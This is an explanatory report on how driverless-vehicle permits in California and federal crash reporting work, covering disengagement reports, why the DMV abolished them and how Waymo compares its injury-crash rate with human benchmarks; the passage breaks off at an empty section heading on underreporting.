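# Disengagement reports and published crash records as evidence for trusting driverless vehicles

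## Driverless vehicles, their permits and the records they produce

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck that travels on public roads with no human driver inside. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which passengers hail with a phone. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco and Los Angeles. A company needs permission from public authorities before it may test its vehicles, take the human out of the driver's seat or sell rides, and often again before it expands into a larger area. To support its request, it relies largely on records of how often human testers had to take over from the system and how often its vehicles crashed compared with human drivers. California has required companies to file such records since 2014, and the federal government since 2021.

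### What an automated driving system is

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, uses the same levels and sets them out in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, but not both. A Level 2 system can do both, but the human driver must stay fully engaged the whole time. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take back control when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over within its limits, and anyone on board is a passenger. A Level 5 system would do all the driving in all circumstances. Level 4 is the highest level on the road today, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh,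 Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a crash study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

Regulators call a system at Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver. That task consists of steering, braking, watching the road and deciding on maneuvers, but not choosing the destination. The level depends on what the developer is building, so a Level 4 prototype counts as an ADS even while an employee monitors it from behind the wheel. That employee may be doing much the same job as the owner of a Level 2 car, but the two vehicles fall under different permit and reporting rules.

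A Level 4 system is meant to drive only within its operational design domain, which is a defined set of places, roads, speeds and weather. A domain might be the surface streets of a single city, in daylight and without snow. When something fails or the vehicle is about to leave its domain, the system has to bring the vehicle to a stable stop.

People can support the driving system from inside the vehicle or from a distance. A safety driver is a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the system during testing and can take over at once. For staff who work at a distance, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, defines two roles. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal when it meets a situation it cannot manage. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates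 in real time. "Driverless" therefore means that nobody in the vehicle is driving, even if the system has human help from elsewhere. Federal crash data make the type of help harder to identify because, as Teoh and colleagues note, one entry in the reporting form covers both remote driving and remote assistance.

### Who gives permission

California requires a separate DMV permit for each of three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, the DMV's term for use by the general public or for commercial service. The first permit dates from September 2014. The other two became available on April 2, 2018, by which time 50 companies could already test with a driver, as PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) reported. Companies may carry members of the public during testing but may not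 charge them, a ban that California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* keeps in place.

The 2026 rules require companies to take the steps in order, with a minimum test mileage at each and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. To get a deployment permit under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must also name its operational design domain and certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves in areas outside it.

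The DMV decides whether the vehicles may use the road and under what conditions. To run a robotaxi service, a company also needs authorization from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport. The DMV's new rules did not change the CPUC's separate requirements, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. NHTSA handles defects and does not license robotaxi services. It can demand information from manufacturers, open investigations and have unsafe vehicles or software recalled.

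Because the agencies have different responsibilities, each asked for the data its own job required, and none set out to measure whether driverless vehicles are safer than human drivers.

### The records

Five streams of data supply nearly all the public evidence.

| Record | Who files it | What triggers a report | Mileage included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement reports | Holders of California testing permits, yearly, to the DMV (abolished by the 2026 rules) | Automated driving switched off because of a failure or for safety | Yes, test miles |
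| Form OL 316 | Holders of California testing permits, within 10 days, to the DMV | A collision with any property damage, injury or death | No |
| Standing General Order | Companies named by NHTSA, within five days or monthly, to NHTSA | A crash above set thresholds with automation in use shortly before | No |
| CPUC quarterly reports | Robotaxi companies in the CPUC's programs | The end of each quarter | Yes, for passenger service in California |
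| Voluntary mileage | Waymo; other companies little or nothing | The company's own choice | Yes, driverless miles |

A disengagement occurs when automated driving is switched off during testing. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* limited the term to cases where the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The California DMV dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It replaced them with reports of system failures, hard braking, vehicles stranded in traffic, and mileage. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that some of the new provisions would take effect immediately and others over the following months.

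Any damage is enough to require Form OL 316, the state's collision report. Teoh and colleagues observe that many of the incidents on file would not reach the $1,000 in damage at which states typically expect a human driver to report a crash. California DMV (2026) counts 915 of these reports received by January 9, 2026. The rule in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* applied only to vehicles operating under either of the two testing permits, so it did not cover paid robotaxi service, which runs under the deployment permit. The CPUC's *CPED Staff Proposal* would require robotaxi companies to report collisions during deployment, in reports modeled on the DMV's form.

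### The federal crash reports

The Standing General Order is the main source for crashes outside California and for commercial service everywhere. NHTSA issued it on June 29, 2021 and served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing businesses. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reports that an amendment that August set up an electronic portal without changing anything of substance. A second amendment followed in 2023. The third, which now applies, was issued in April 2025, took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs for three years from the date of issue.

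The order covers automated driving systems and, less fully, Level 2 driver assistance. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Without the 30-second window, the data would omit crashes in which the system handed back control just before impact. The definition of a crash also includes some in which the vehicle itself hit nothing. When two other cars collide after a robotaxi brakes suddenly, the robotaxi is "involved" if its braking contributed to the collision or someone alleges that it did.

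Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any crash involving an automated driving system. They had to report crashes with serious consequences promptly and the rest monthly. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), written for the law firm's clients, says of the monthly reports that "any injury or property damage qualifies". The records from those years therefore include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

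The third amendment still requires two kinds of report but narrows the monthly one. Within five days, a company must report any crash in which someone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment, an air bag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle hits a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The towing criterion applies only to automated driving systems. The company must report any other crash monthly if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000, if its own vehicle was the only one involved, or if its vehicle struck another vehicle or an object.

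Since June 2025, a company no longer has to report a crash in which another car bumps its robotaxi from behind at a red light, doing $600 of damage and hurting nobody. If the robotaxi rolls forward into the car ahead and does the same damage, the company must still report it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice defending its crash-reporting order against requests for changes, describes this filtering as deliberate, because reports of minor "fender benders" had seldom led to anything and many concerned stationary vehicles that someone else had hit. An injury to someone in a car also no longer triggers a report by itself if the person does not go to a hospital.

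The June 2025 amendment is a sensible way to look for defects, but it means crash counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable. Reports per mile should fall even if the vehicles drive exactly as before. The mix of crashes should also change, because the amendment removes minor crashes in which others hit the robotaxi but keeps those in which the robotaxi did the hitting. An uncorrected chart spanning the date would show the fleet having fewer crashes and causing a larger share of them, even if neither had changed.

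The raw files need cleaning. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records of Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 covered only 977 separate incidents. Companies had filed updates as new records, and two companies, such as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, had often reported the same crash. The third amendment eliminates most of the double filing.

Companies write these reports themselves. They have a reason to be truthful, because they can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for a late, incomplete or false report, and NHTSA compares the filings with police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints. But NHTSA has declined to require independent verification or to collect near misses. Outside readers also see less than the agency does, because a company may claim confidentiality for the version of the system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational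 design domain, and the written account of what happened. The written account is often the only place where a reader can learn who hit whom and how hard.

### From counts to rates, and from rates to permission

A crash count means little without the distance driven. Suppose one company has 10 crashes in 5 million miles and another has 2 crashes in 200,000 miles. The first has 10 ÷ 5 = 2 crashes per million miles, and the second has 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10, which is five times the rate despite fewer crashes. The second company's rate is also much less certain, because one more crash would raise it from 10 to 15, while one more would raise the first company's rate only from 2 to 2.2. The human crash rate with which a company compares its own is called the human benchmark. If human drivers on the same streets have 4 crashes of the same kind per million miles, the first company's rate is half the benchmark.

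The federal reports count crashes but not the miles driven, so they can't provide a crash rate on their own. Commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage as well, but it refused, saying the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. No other national rule requires companies to publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily. Its vehicles drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, and in 2024 they drove 20.9 million there, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles. Waymo calls these rider-only miles, but Teoh and colleagues prefer the term driverless operation because in many cases the car had no rider either. Other operators publish very limited mileage or none, so almost everything outsiders can say about crash rates concerns Waymo and relies on mileage that Waymo itself supplies.

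When a company asks for wider permission, it uses its past crash rate to predict future safety. Its vehicles, running certain software in certain places, crashed less often per million miles than human drivers did. The company, or a regulator it persuades, concludes that they will be acceptably safe in a larger or different operation, such as one with more cars, another city, faster roads or worse weather. This conclusion follows only if the reports capture the events that matter, the human benchmark describes comparable driving, and the new operation is similar enough to the old one for the rate to carry over. That similarity depends partly on the operational design domain. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways from 2021 through 2024, so the tens of millions of miles they drove in those years include no freeway driving from which to predict a freeway crash rate.

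## Disengagement reports: what they counted and why California dropped them

Until a company has driverless miles, its operating record consists of test driving with a person behind the wheel. For about a decade, the main public measure of that driving was California's count of disengagements. Campaigners and the trade press treated a company's test miles per disengagement as a score for its technology. California abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. The score had always been weak because the companies decided much of what went into it.

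### From a takeover to a published row

In tests with a safety driver, the former section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations counted a disengagement only when a failure was detected or when safety required the driver to take over immediately. In tests without a driver, it counted deactivations required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. A takeover counted if the driver grabbed the wheel as the car drifted toward a cyclist, but not if the driver took the wheel to park at the end of a shift. Many takeovers fall between these two examples.

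Suppose a test car in San Francisco comes up behind a delivery van parked in its lane. The car edges left to pass while a bus approaches from the other direction. The car begins to slow, but the safety driver isn't sure it will stop in time and takes the wheel. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

The company influences whether a disengagement happens, because it trains its safety drivers and tells them how early to step in. A driver told to wait a second longer might see the car stop by itself, and the company would then have no disengagement to report.

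Employees afterward have to decide whether safety required the takeover. The regulation required the company to keep data on disengagements but gave no test for making this decision. The trade publication The Robot Report observed that each company had to determine for itself what a disengagement was, and gave simulation as an example. Engineers can replay the scene on a computer without the driver's intervention. If the simulated car stops short of the bus, the company may conclude that safety did not require the takeover and leave it out. Another company, interpreting the same rule differently, might report every takeover that its drivers made out of concern for safety.

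Under the regulation, a company that reported a disengagement had to state the type of road, whether a driver was on board, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. The company also had to describe the facts behind the event in language that a non-technical reader could follow. The same event could be described as "Driver took over because the system reacted late to an oncoming bus" or as "precautionary takeover near a parked van". The regulation did not require the speed, the distance to the bus or the version of the software.

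The company then adds up the miles each vehicle drove in automated mode each month. The report includes only miles driven under a testing permit, so a company that also holds a deployment permit changes its total when it moves a route or a group of vehicles from testing into commercial service.

The reporting year ran from December 1 to November 30, and the report was due on January 1. A takeover on December 2, 2024 went into a report due thirteen months later, and the DMV announced the results on February 20, 2026. The delay could be longer for a new permit holder, because its first report covered the period from the permit date to November 30 of the following year. A company that received its permit in January 2024 would have reported almost 23 months of early testing in one filing.

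The DMV did punish companies that filed nothing. CollisionWeek, which covers the collision repair business, reported that the agency suspended a testing permit for this reason in 2021, and The Robot Report named Pegasus Technology Holdings as the company suspended over the 2023 reports. A takeover that a company has judged not worth reporting is much harder to find than a missing report, because the company holds the recording.

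### The last published year

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the DMV's data to compare Waymo, the Amazon-owned robotaxi developer Zoox, and Nuro, which supplies the driving system for a robotaxi that Uber plans to offer.

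| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These three companies account for about 4.7 million of the 9 million miles. Consumer Watchdog did not list who drove the rest.

Ranking the companies by this table would put Zoox ahead, with a figure three times Waymo's and 94 times Nuro's. The main problem with this ranking is that the table doesn't show where each company drove, what it was testing, or how it decided what to report. Chance is a smaller problem. Zoox's figure depends on 20 events in a year, and ten more would have cut it from 60,682 miles to 40,455, but the gap between Zoox and Waymo is too wide for chance to explain easily.

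The DMV warned in its annual releases that the reports were meant to show what each permit holder was doing and were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". But it published miles and disengagements together for every company, in the same format and on the same day, so readers were bound to compare them.

### What Nuro's fall could mean

Comparing one company's reports from different years should be more reliable than comparing different companies, and Nuro's last two reports are a good test of this. In the 2024 reporting year, Nuro drove 210,544 miles and recorded 103 disengagements, an average of one every 2,044 miles. In 2025 it drove 157,561 miles and recorded 244, an average of one every 646 miles. Its rate of disengagements per mile roughly tripled.

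At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements over 157,561 miles, but it reported 244. If disengagements happen independently of one another, chance would typically move the yearly count by about 9 in either direction, which is roughly the square root of 77. The difference is far too large to be chance, so something about Nuro's testing changed.

The software may have gotten worse, perhaps because an update introduced faults. Consumer Watchdog interpreted the results similarly, calling them "unsuccessful" and using them to argue against Uber's plans. The group was also fighting an Uber ballot measure on legal liability, so it had a reason to prefer the harshest reading.

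The routes may also have become harder. As a hypothetical example, say Nuro's system needs a takeover every 4,000 miles on easy streets and every 400 miles on difficult ones, and neither rate changes from year to year. If 11 percent of its miles are on difficult streets, it averages about 2,000 miles per disengagement. If that share rises to 58 percent, the average falls to about 640. The change in streets would produce almost the whole drop without any change in the software. A company preparing to launch a robotaxi in San Francisco, as Nuro was, would have good reason to shift its testing toward the hardest streets it expected to serve.

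Or Nuro may have told its safety drivers to be more careful. Suppose a doubtful situation, such as the one with the van and the bus, comes up every 500 miles, or about 421 times in 2024 and 315 times in 2025. If drivers took over in a quarter of these situations in the first year and just over three quarters in the second, the counts would be about 103 and 244. The published figure would then be three times worse even though the car and the streets had stayed the same and testing had become safer.

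The old reports contain too little information to decide between these explanations. Companies did not have to include the software version, so readers could not match disengagements to updates. Companies had to state the type of road for each disengagement but gave mileage only by vehicle and month, so readers could count Nuro's disengagements on streets and on freeways but could not calculate a rate for either. The reports also left out the instructions given to safety drivers. Nuro's employees could probably settle the question quickly with the company's own logs.

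### Earlier years

Totals over a longer period also show how much testing took place and how many companies were still testing, but not how well their cars drove. Test mileage grew from roughly 500,000 miles in the 2017 reports to over 2 million in the 48 reports for 2018, according to CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019). It exceeded 9 million in the 2023 reporting year, then halved to 4,498,066 in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), before returning to over 9 million in 2025. Twenty permit holders did no public road testing in 2024, and nine others filed reports but had stopped testing and left the program.

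Waymo's rate rose some 70 percent, from about 11,000 miles per disengagement in 2018 to 19,234 in 2025. Its technology surely improved over those years, but the two figures cover different kinds of driving. In 2018 Waymo did nearly all its California driving with safety drivers, including on streets it knew well. By 2025 its established San Francisco and Los Angeles service ran without drivers under a deployment permit, so its safety drivers were presumably spending more of their time on new places, new roads and new equipment. As Waymo improved, its easiest miles dropped out of the reports, and a company in that position could get better every year while its published rate stayed flat or fell.

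### What researchers did with the data

Despite these weaknesses, researchers used the reports heavily, because few companies publish any data on how their driving systems fail. Some fitted recurrent-event models, which engineers developed for machines that repeatedly break down and get repaired. With these models, researchers can analyze how failures are spread over the miles driven instead of relying on one average. The total count of failures rises in a straight line with distance if a system stays equally reliable, and the line flattens if the system is improving.

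A common version of the model sets the expected number of disengagements after *m* miles at *a* × *m*^*b*, where *a* sets the scale and *b* the shape of the curve. Disengagements occur at a steady rate if *b* equals 1 and become rarer as miles accumulate if *b* is below 1. With *b* at 0.5, four times the miles would bring only twice the disengagements. Fitting the model to one company's record gives an estimate of how fast the system is improving and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty, which is clearly better than comparing two annual averages.

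The model still treats every disengagement as a machine failure. That is reasonable for a water pump, which either moves water or doesn't, but the number of reported disengagements also depends on how nervous the safety driver is and how the company classifies disengagements. If drivers learn to trust the car and intervene less, *b* will come out below 1 even when the software has not changed. Better statistics can't separate driver trust from software improvement when the reports record only their combined effect.

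Other researchers classified the written causes of disengagements by whether the system had failed to see something, misjudged what another road user would do, planned a poor maneuver or suffered a hardware fault. This helps engineers see which parts of the driving task give the most trouble. But the companies wrote the descriptions, and a disengagement described as "reacted late to an oncoming bus" will end up in a different category from one described as "precautionary takeover". *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier analyses had found large differences between manufacturers in both reporting practice and operating conditions.

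### The case against the measure

Lin and colleagues use the disengagement reports as an example of a wider error: treating data collected for monitoring or legal compliance as if it were designed to compare systems. Their paper offers an argument and no new measurements. They accept that such data can be accurate. A company may report every event that fits the definition, and people may still draw the wrong conclusion from the total.

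They describe four ways this happens, and all four apply here. The event may not measure the relevant ability, since people want to know whether a car can drive safely and a disengagement records that a human stopped it from driving. The opportunity for events may differ, since a mile in dense traffic offers more chances of trouble than a mile on an empty road. The conditions may differ from those the conclusion covers, as when someone uses test results from one district to judge a service in another. And whoever collects the data may shape it, and here that is the company being judged. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparative claim first write an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect the records to the claim. A contract for comparing Zoox with Waymo would have to include the assumptions that both companies drove on similar streets, sorted their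 takeovers in the same way and gave their drivers similar instructions. Nobody outside the companies has the information to check any of these.

Developers had complained about the measure for years. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), which drew on a Reuters report, says that in February 2020 several of them called it neither a relevant nor an accurate way to measure technical progress. They were largely right, although companies have an interest in objecting to numbers that make them look bad.

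The reports also left out much of the testing. Companies did not have to include tests on private tracks, in other states or in simulation, so a company could test its early, less reliable versions in Arizona and bring a better one to California. Systems below Level 3 were also exempt, so a company that classed its system as Level 2 driver assistance filed no reports for it, however much of the driving the software did.

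A more serious gap opened once driverless service began, because companies did not have to report disengagements when driving under a deployment permit. The DMV counted 552,895 driverless test miles across all companies for the 2024 reporting year. Waymo alone published a figure of about 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles for the 2024 calendar year. The reported driverless miles equaled about 3 percent of Waymo's figure for those two cities, so by then the reports covered almost none of the driving that the public encountered on the street.

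The measure also gave companies an incentive to test less safely. A company can improve its figure by improving its software, but also by driving more easy miles or asking its safety drivers to take over less often. Asking drivers to hold back takes no extra work and improves the figure immediately, but it puts the risk on other people on the road. The published counts don't show whether any company did this.

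### What the reports were good for

Consumer Watchdog defended the reports when California was preparing its first rules for driverless service in 2018. In a statement carried by Automotive Testing Technology International, it said that crash and disengagement reports "give the public a window into the state of self-driving technology". It had a point, because companies chose which videos and statistics to publish, and the reports were the only regular public account of test driving that they were required to give. The reports also showed which companies were testing and how much, which is how the public learned that twenty permit holders had done no road testing in 2024.

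Disengagement reports could also help to show that a system wasn't ready, although they could not show that it was. Under a definition that left it plenty of discretion, Nuro judged that 244 events in a year were failures or takeovers required for safety. Even if half of them were overcautious, the remaining 122 come to about one every 1,300 miles. That is a good reason to keep the safety driver in the conditions where Nuro was testing, whatever caused the rate to rise. A figure of 60,682 miles is not equally good evidence for removing the driver, because a company can reach it with a very good system, easy roads or a generous reading of the rule.

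Supporters of the reports could also argue for repairing them. In its 2023–2024 session, the California Legislature considered AB 3061, a bill that would have required companies, starting in July 2025, to report disengagements during deployment as well as testing. This would have addressed the missing driverless miles, but not the companies' discretion. In February 2026, the DMV still did not require such reports for deployed vehicles.

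### How the DMV changed its mind

The DMV first tried to fix the reports. The rules it proposed on April 25, 2025 would have kept disengagement reporting and made it much stricter. California DMV's *Express Terms*, the marked-up text of the regulations, still shows the deleted wording. Companies would have had to report monthly and count any takeover that the test driver judged appropriate, regardless of what a later simulation predicted. The main exceptions were planned tests and reaching the edge of the mapped area. Each entry would have included coordinates, the software version and a cause chosen from a fixed list, which separated errors in mapping, perception, prediction and motion planning.

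This draft addressed several faults in the old reports. The company would have had to report the takeover involving the van and the bus because the driver thought it appropriate, and could not have used a replay to exclude it. With software versions in the file, an outsider could have checked whether Nuro's disengagements clustered after an update. The draft would not have accounted for differences between routes, and it would have strengthened the incentive to hold back, since every intervention would have counted.

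The comment period ended on June 9, 2025, and the DMV held a public hearing the next day. According to the DMV, industry was "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting" and argued that other measures were more directly connected to safety. In December the department published a revised text that removed disengagements. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that stakeholders had asked for reports of system failures instead, to avoid burdensome reporting of routine deactivations, and that the department agreed. After another round of comments, the rules took effect on April 28, 2026.

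The former section 227.50 required companies to report disengagements only when they detected a failure or when safe operation required a takeover. In its final statement, the DMV justified dropping the reports partly by saying that the section had covered any deactivation of automated driving, "including precautionary or routine interventions". The section did not cover routine switch-offs, and it arguably covered precautionary takeovers, depending on how strictly a company read "requires". The DMV's description fits its abandoned 2025 draft better than the rule that had applied for years.

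The description may reflect how companies reported in practice. Some may have reported more than they had to, and a regulator reading thousands of trivial entries might reasonably conclude that the rule required them. But judging the new rules depends on why the old reports failed. A narrower definition solves the problem if the old one was too broad. If the problem was that each company decided for itself which takeovers were necessary, a narrower definition would change which cases are in doubt but still leave the decision to each company.

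### What companies report now

Several kinds of report replace the single count of disengagements. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, lists the reports each permit requires.

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
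| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

System failures are the closest successor to disengagements. The full term, "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", comes from the SAE standard that defines the levels of automation. It means a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably continuing its part of the driving. The company must report each case in which a test driver took over in response to such a failure, with the time, coordinates and cause. The rule expressly requires this regardless of what simulations predict. That requirement was also in the 2025 draft, and it fills one of the gaps in the old reports.

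The word "malfunction" may also let companies leave out takeovers prompted by a car's bad decisions. Suppose a test car wrongly predicts that a cyclist will give way and turns across a cycle lane, and the safety driver brakes hard to prevent a collision. Every sensor and computer is working as designed. Under the old definition this was plainly a disengagement, because safety required the driver to take immediate control. Under the new one, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned and that it had nothing to report. A company or the DMV could also read the rule more broadly, because it includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited" and lists "actions of other road users" among the causes. If the narrow reading prevails, the reports will omit the takeovers that are most useful for judging how well the car drives.

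Immobilization reports cover cases in which a driverless vehicle stops in the road and a person has to drive it away, on the spot or remotely. They include how long the vehicle was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They record a problem that crash reports miss and, unlike the disengagement reports, they cover commercial robotaxis.

Hard braking is the most objective of the new measures. A company must report any braking event in which the vehicle slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour), at a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared (about half the force of gravity), for at least half a second. The vehicle's instruments measure this, so nobody has to judge whether safety required the braking. It is less clear what each event means, since a car may brake hard because a child has run out or because it has mistaken a shadow for a child. Companies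 must record the type of object that triggered the braking, which may help distinguish these cases. But the DMV dropped its plan to make companies explain the causes of each event because they would have had to review the events manually.

The DMV also limited braking reports to roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. It reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there, and that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. But robotaxis do much of their driving on city streets with lower limits, where companies don't have to file a braking report even when a test car brakes violently for no reason.

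The mileage requirement may be the most valuable part of the package. It now covers deployment, so a robotaxi company has to give the DMV the distance it drives commercially as well as in testing. The DMV also replaced its own collision form with copies of the federal crash reports for crashes in California, so the state no longer collects reports of minor collisions that fall below the federal thresholds. If the DMV releases the mileage and crash files as it released the old ones, anyone can calculate crash rates for companies that have never published their mileage.

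For a commercial robotaxi service, the new reports cover crashes, breakdowns in the road and miles, but not remote help that keeps the vehicle moving. The abandoned draft would have counted a disengagement in driverless testing whenever a remote driver or assistant stepped in to drive or bring the vehicle to a safe stop, even without a request from the system. Under the adopted rules, the reports can be the same for a robotaxi that often needs remote advice and one that rarely does, as long as neither gets stuck.

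### When the old reports end

The new monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. The DMV's memo gives no date for a final round of disengagement reports. The old rule would have required companies to report by January 1, 2027, on the year from December 2025 to November 2026, but that rule no longer exists.

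Unless the DMV asks for a final filing, the reports it published in February 2026 will be the last, leaving no public record of takeovers between December 1, 2025 and late August 2026, almost nine months of testing. The new data also can't be used to extend the old trend. If Nuro reports 40 system failures next year after 244 disengagements in 2025, the drop could come from a better system or from the narrower definition.

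## How Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo's vehicles were in 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles. The company estimates that human drivers would have been in 3.77 per million miles in the same places. Both figures come from Waymo's Safety Impact Hub, a web page that the company updates as it files new federal crash reports. They cover 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Unlike disengagement counts, the comparison covers driving with nobody at the wheel and measures harm to people.

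Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police records in several steps, and most disagreement about the estimate could arise from those steps.

### Which crashes Waymo counts

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it files under the Standing General Order, and it publishes the number of driverless miles its cars have driven in each city. It groups the crashes by four outcomes, and a crash can count under more than one.

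| Outcome | What counts | Are the human figures corrected for unreported crashes? |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Someone involved in the crash reports an injury, inside or outside the Waymo vehicle | Yes |
| Airbag in any vehicle | An airbag deploys in any vehicle in the crash | No |
| Airbag in the Waymo vehicle | An airbag deploys in Waymo's own vehicle | No |
| Serious injury or worse | Police record an incapacitating injury or a death | No |

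The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. If a driver runs into a Waymo car stopped at a red light and gets hurt, the crash counts toward Waymo's crash rate.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which its vehicle was parked in a proper parking space or made no contact with anything. Police databases do not count such vehicles as crashed either, so the exclusion keeps the two rates comparable. But it also means that when a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and two cars behind it hit each other, the crash does not count toward Waymo's rate, though it may appear in the federal file. The human benchmark also omits drivers who cause a crash this way without making contact.

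Waymo also plays down its total number of crashes, with good reason. For most of the period, the federal order covered almost any contact that left a mark, while police records include only the crashes that someone reported. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, and people rarely call the police about such minor collisions.

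In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work for Waymo, rightly reject the conclusion by Cummings (2024) that Waymo crashed four times as often as people do. Cummings compared the 16.5 crashes of any severity per million miles that Waymo reported in San Francisco with a national rate for human drivers of 4.1, which counts only police-reported crashes.

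Kusano and colleagues called the results for minor crashes inconclusive. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 57 percent above a human benchmark of 10.5 crashes per million miles, which was based on police reports and corrected for unreported crashes. But it was 70 percent below a benchmark of 64.9, which came from a study that had put cameras and sensors in ride-hailing cars. Waymo now concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

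A June 2025 amendment to the federal order may have made Waymo's injury count less complete. Waymo states on the hub that the order requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury, but the amendment dropped that requirement for some minor injuries to people in cars. Waymo may still report those crashes, and there are probably few of them, but each one it leaves out lowers its injury rate without changing the human benchmark. The airbag outcomes are not affected, because Waymo must still report every deployment.

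### Crashes and crashed vehicles

If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But each driver crashed once in 100 miles, so the rate of crashed vehicles is one per 100 miles.

Now a robotaxi travels 100 miles and collides with somebody's private car. The robotaxi company records one crash but doesn't count the private car's miles, so the robotaxi's rate is one crash per 100 miles. The robotaxi has crashed as often as each of the two human drivers, but comparing its rate with their figure of 0.5 makes it look twice as dangerous.

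The right measure for both Waymo and human drivers is the crashed-vehicle rate, which is the number of vehicles involved in crashes, whoever was at fault, divided by the miles driven. Government summaries usually give the number of crashes instead, and comparing human crashes with automated crashed vehicles always makes human drivers look better than they are. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) calculates the size of the difference. American police reported 5.93 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, a difference of 78 percent. The paper, written entirely by Waymo employees, names five earlier studies that made this mistake.

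### Building the human benchmark

Scanlon and colleagues started with police-reported crashes from 2022 in the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and divided the number of vehicles involved by state estimates of the miles driven there. They included only passenger vehicles on surface streets, to match the driving Waymo did. Leaving out freeways raised the human crash rate by 10 percent in the Phoenix area and by 33 percent in San Francisco, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, later added freeway benchmarks, but the hub still compares surface streets only.

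The choice of county matters even more. Police in San Francisco recorded 3.98 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.54 in Los Angeles County, 1.24 in the Phoenix area and 1.21 in the country as a whole. Any fleet that drives mostly in San Francisco would look bad against a national benchmark.

The human crash rates cover everyone who drove, including people who were drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo calls this the status quo. The comparison measures its vehicles against current traffic, which is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver.

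#### The underreporting correction

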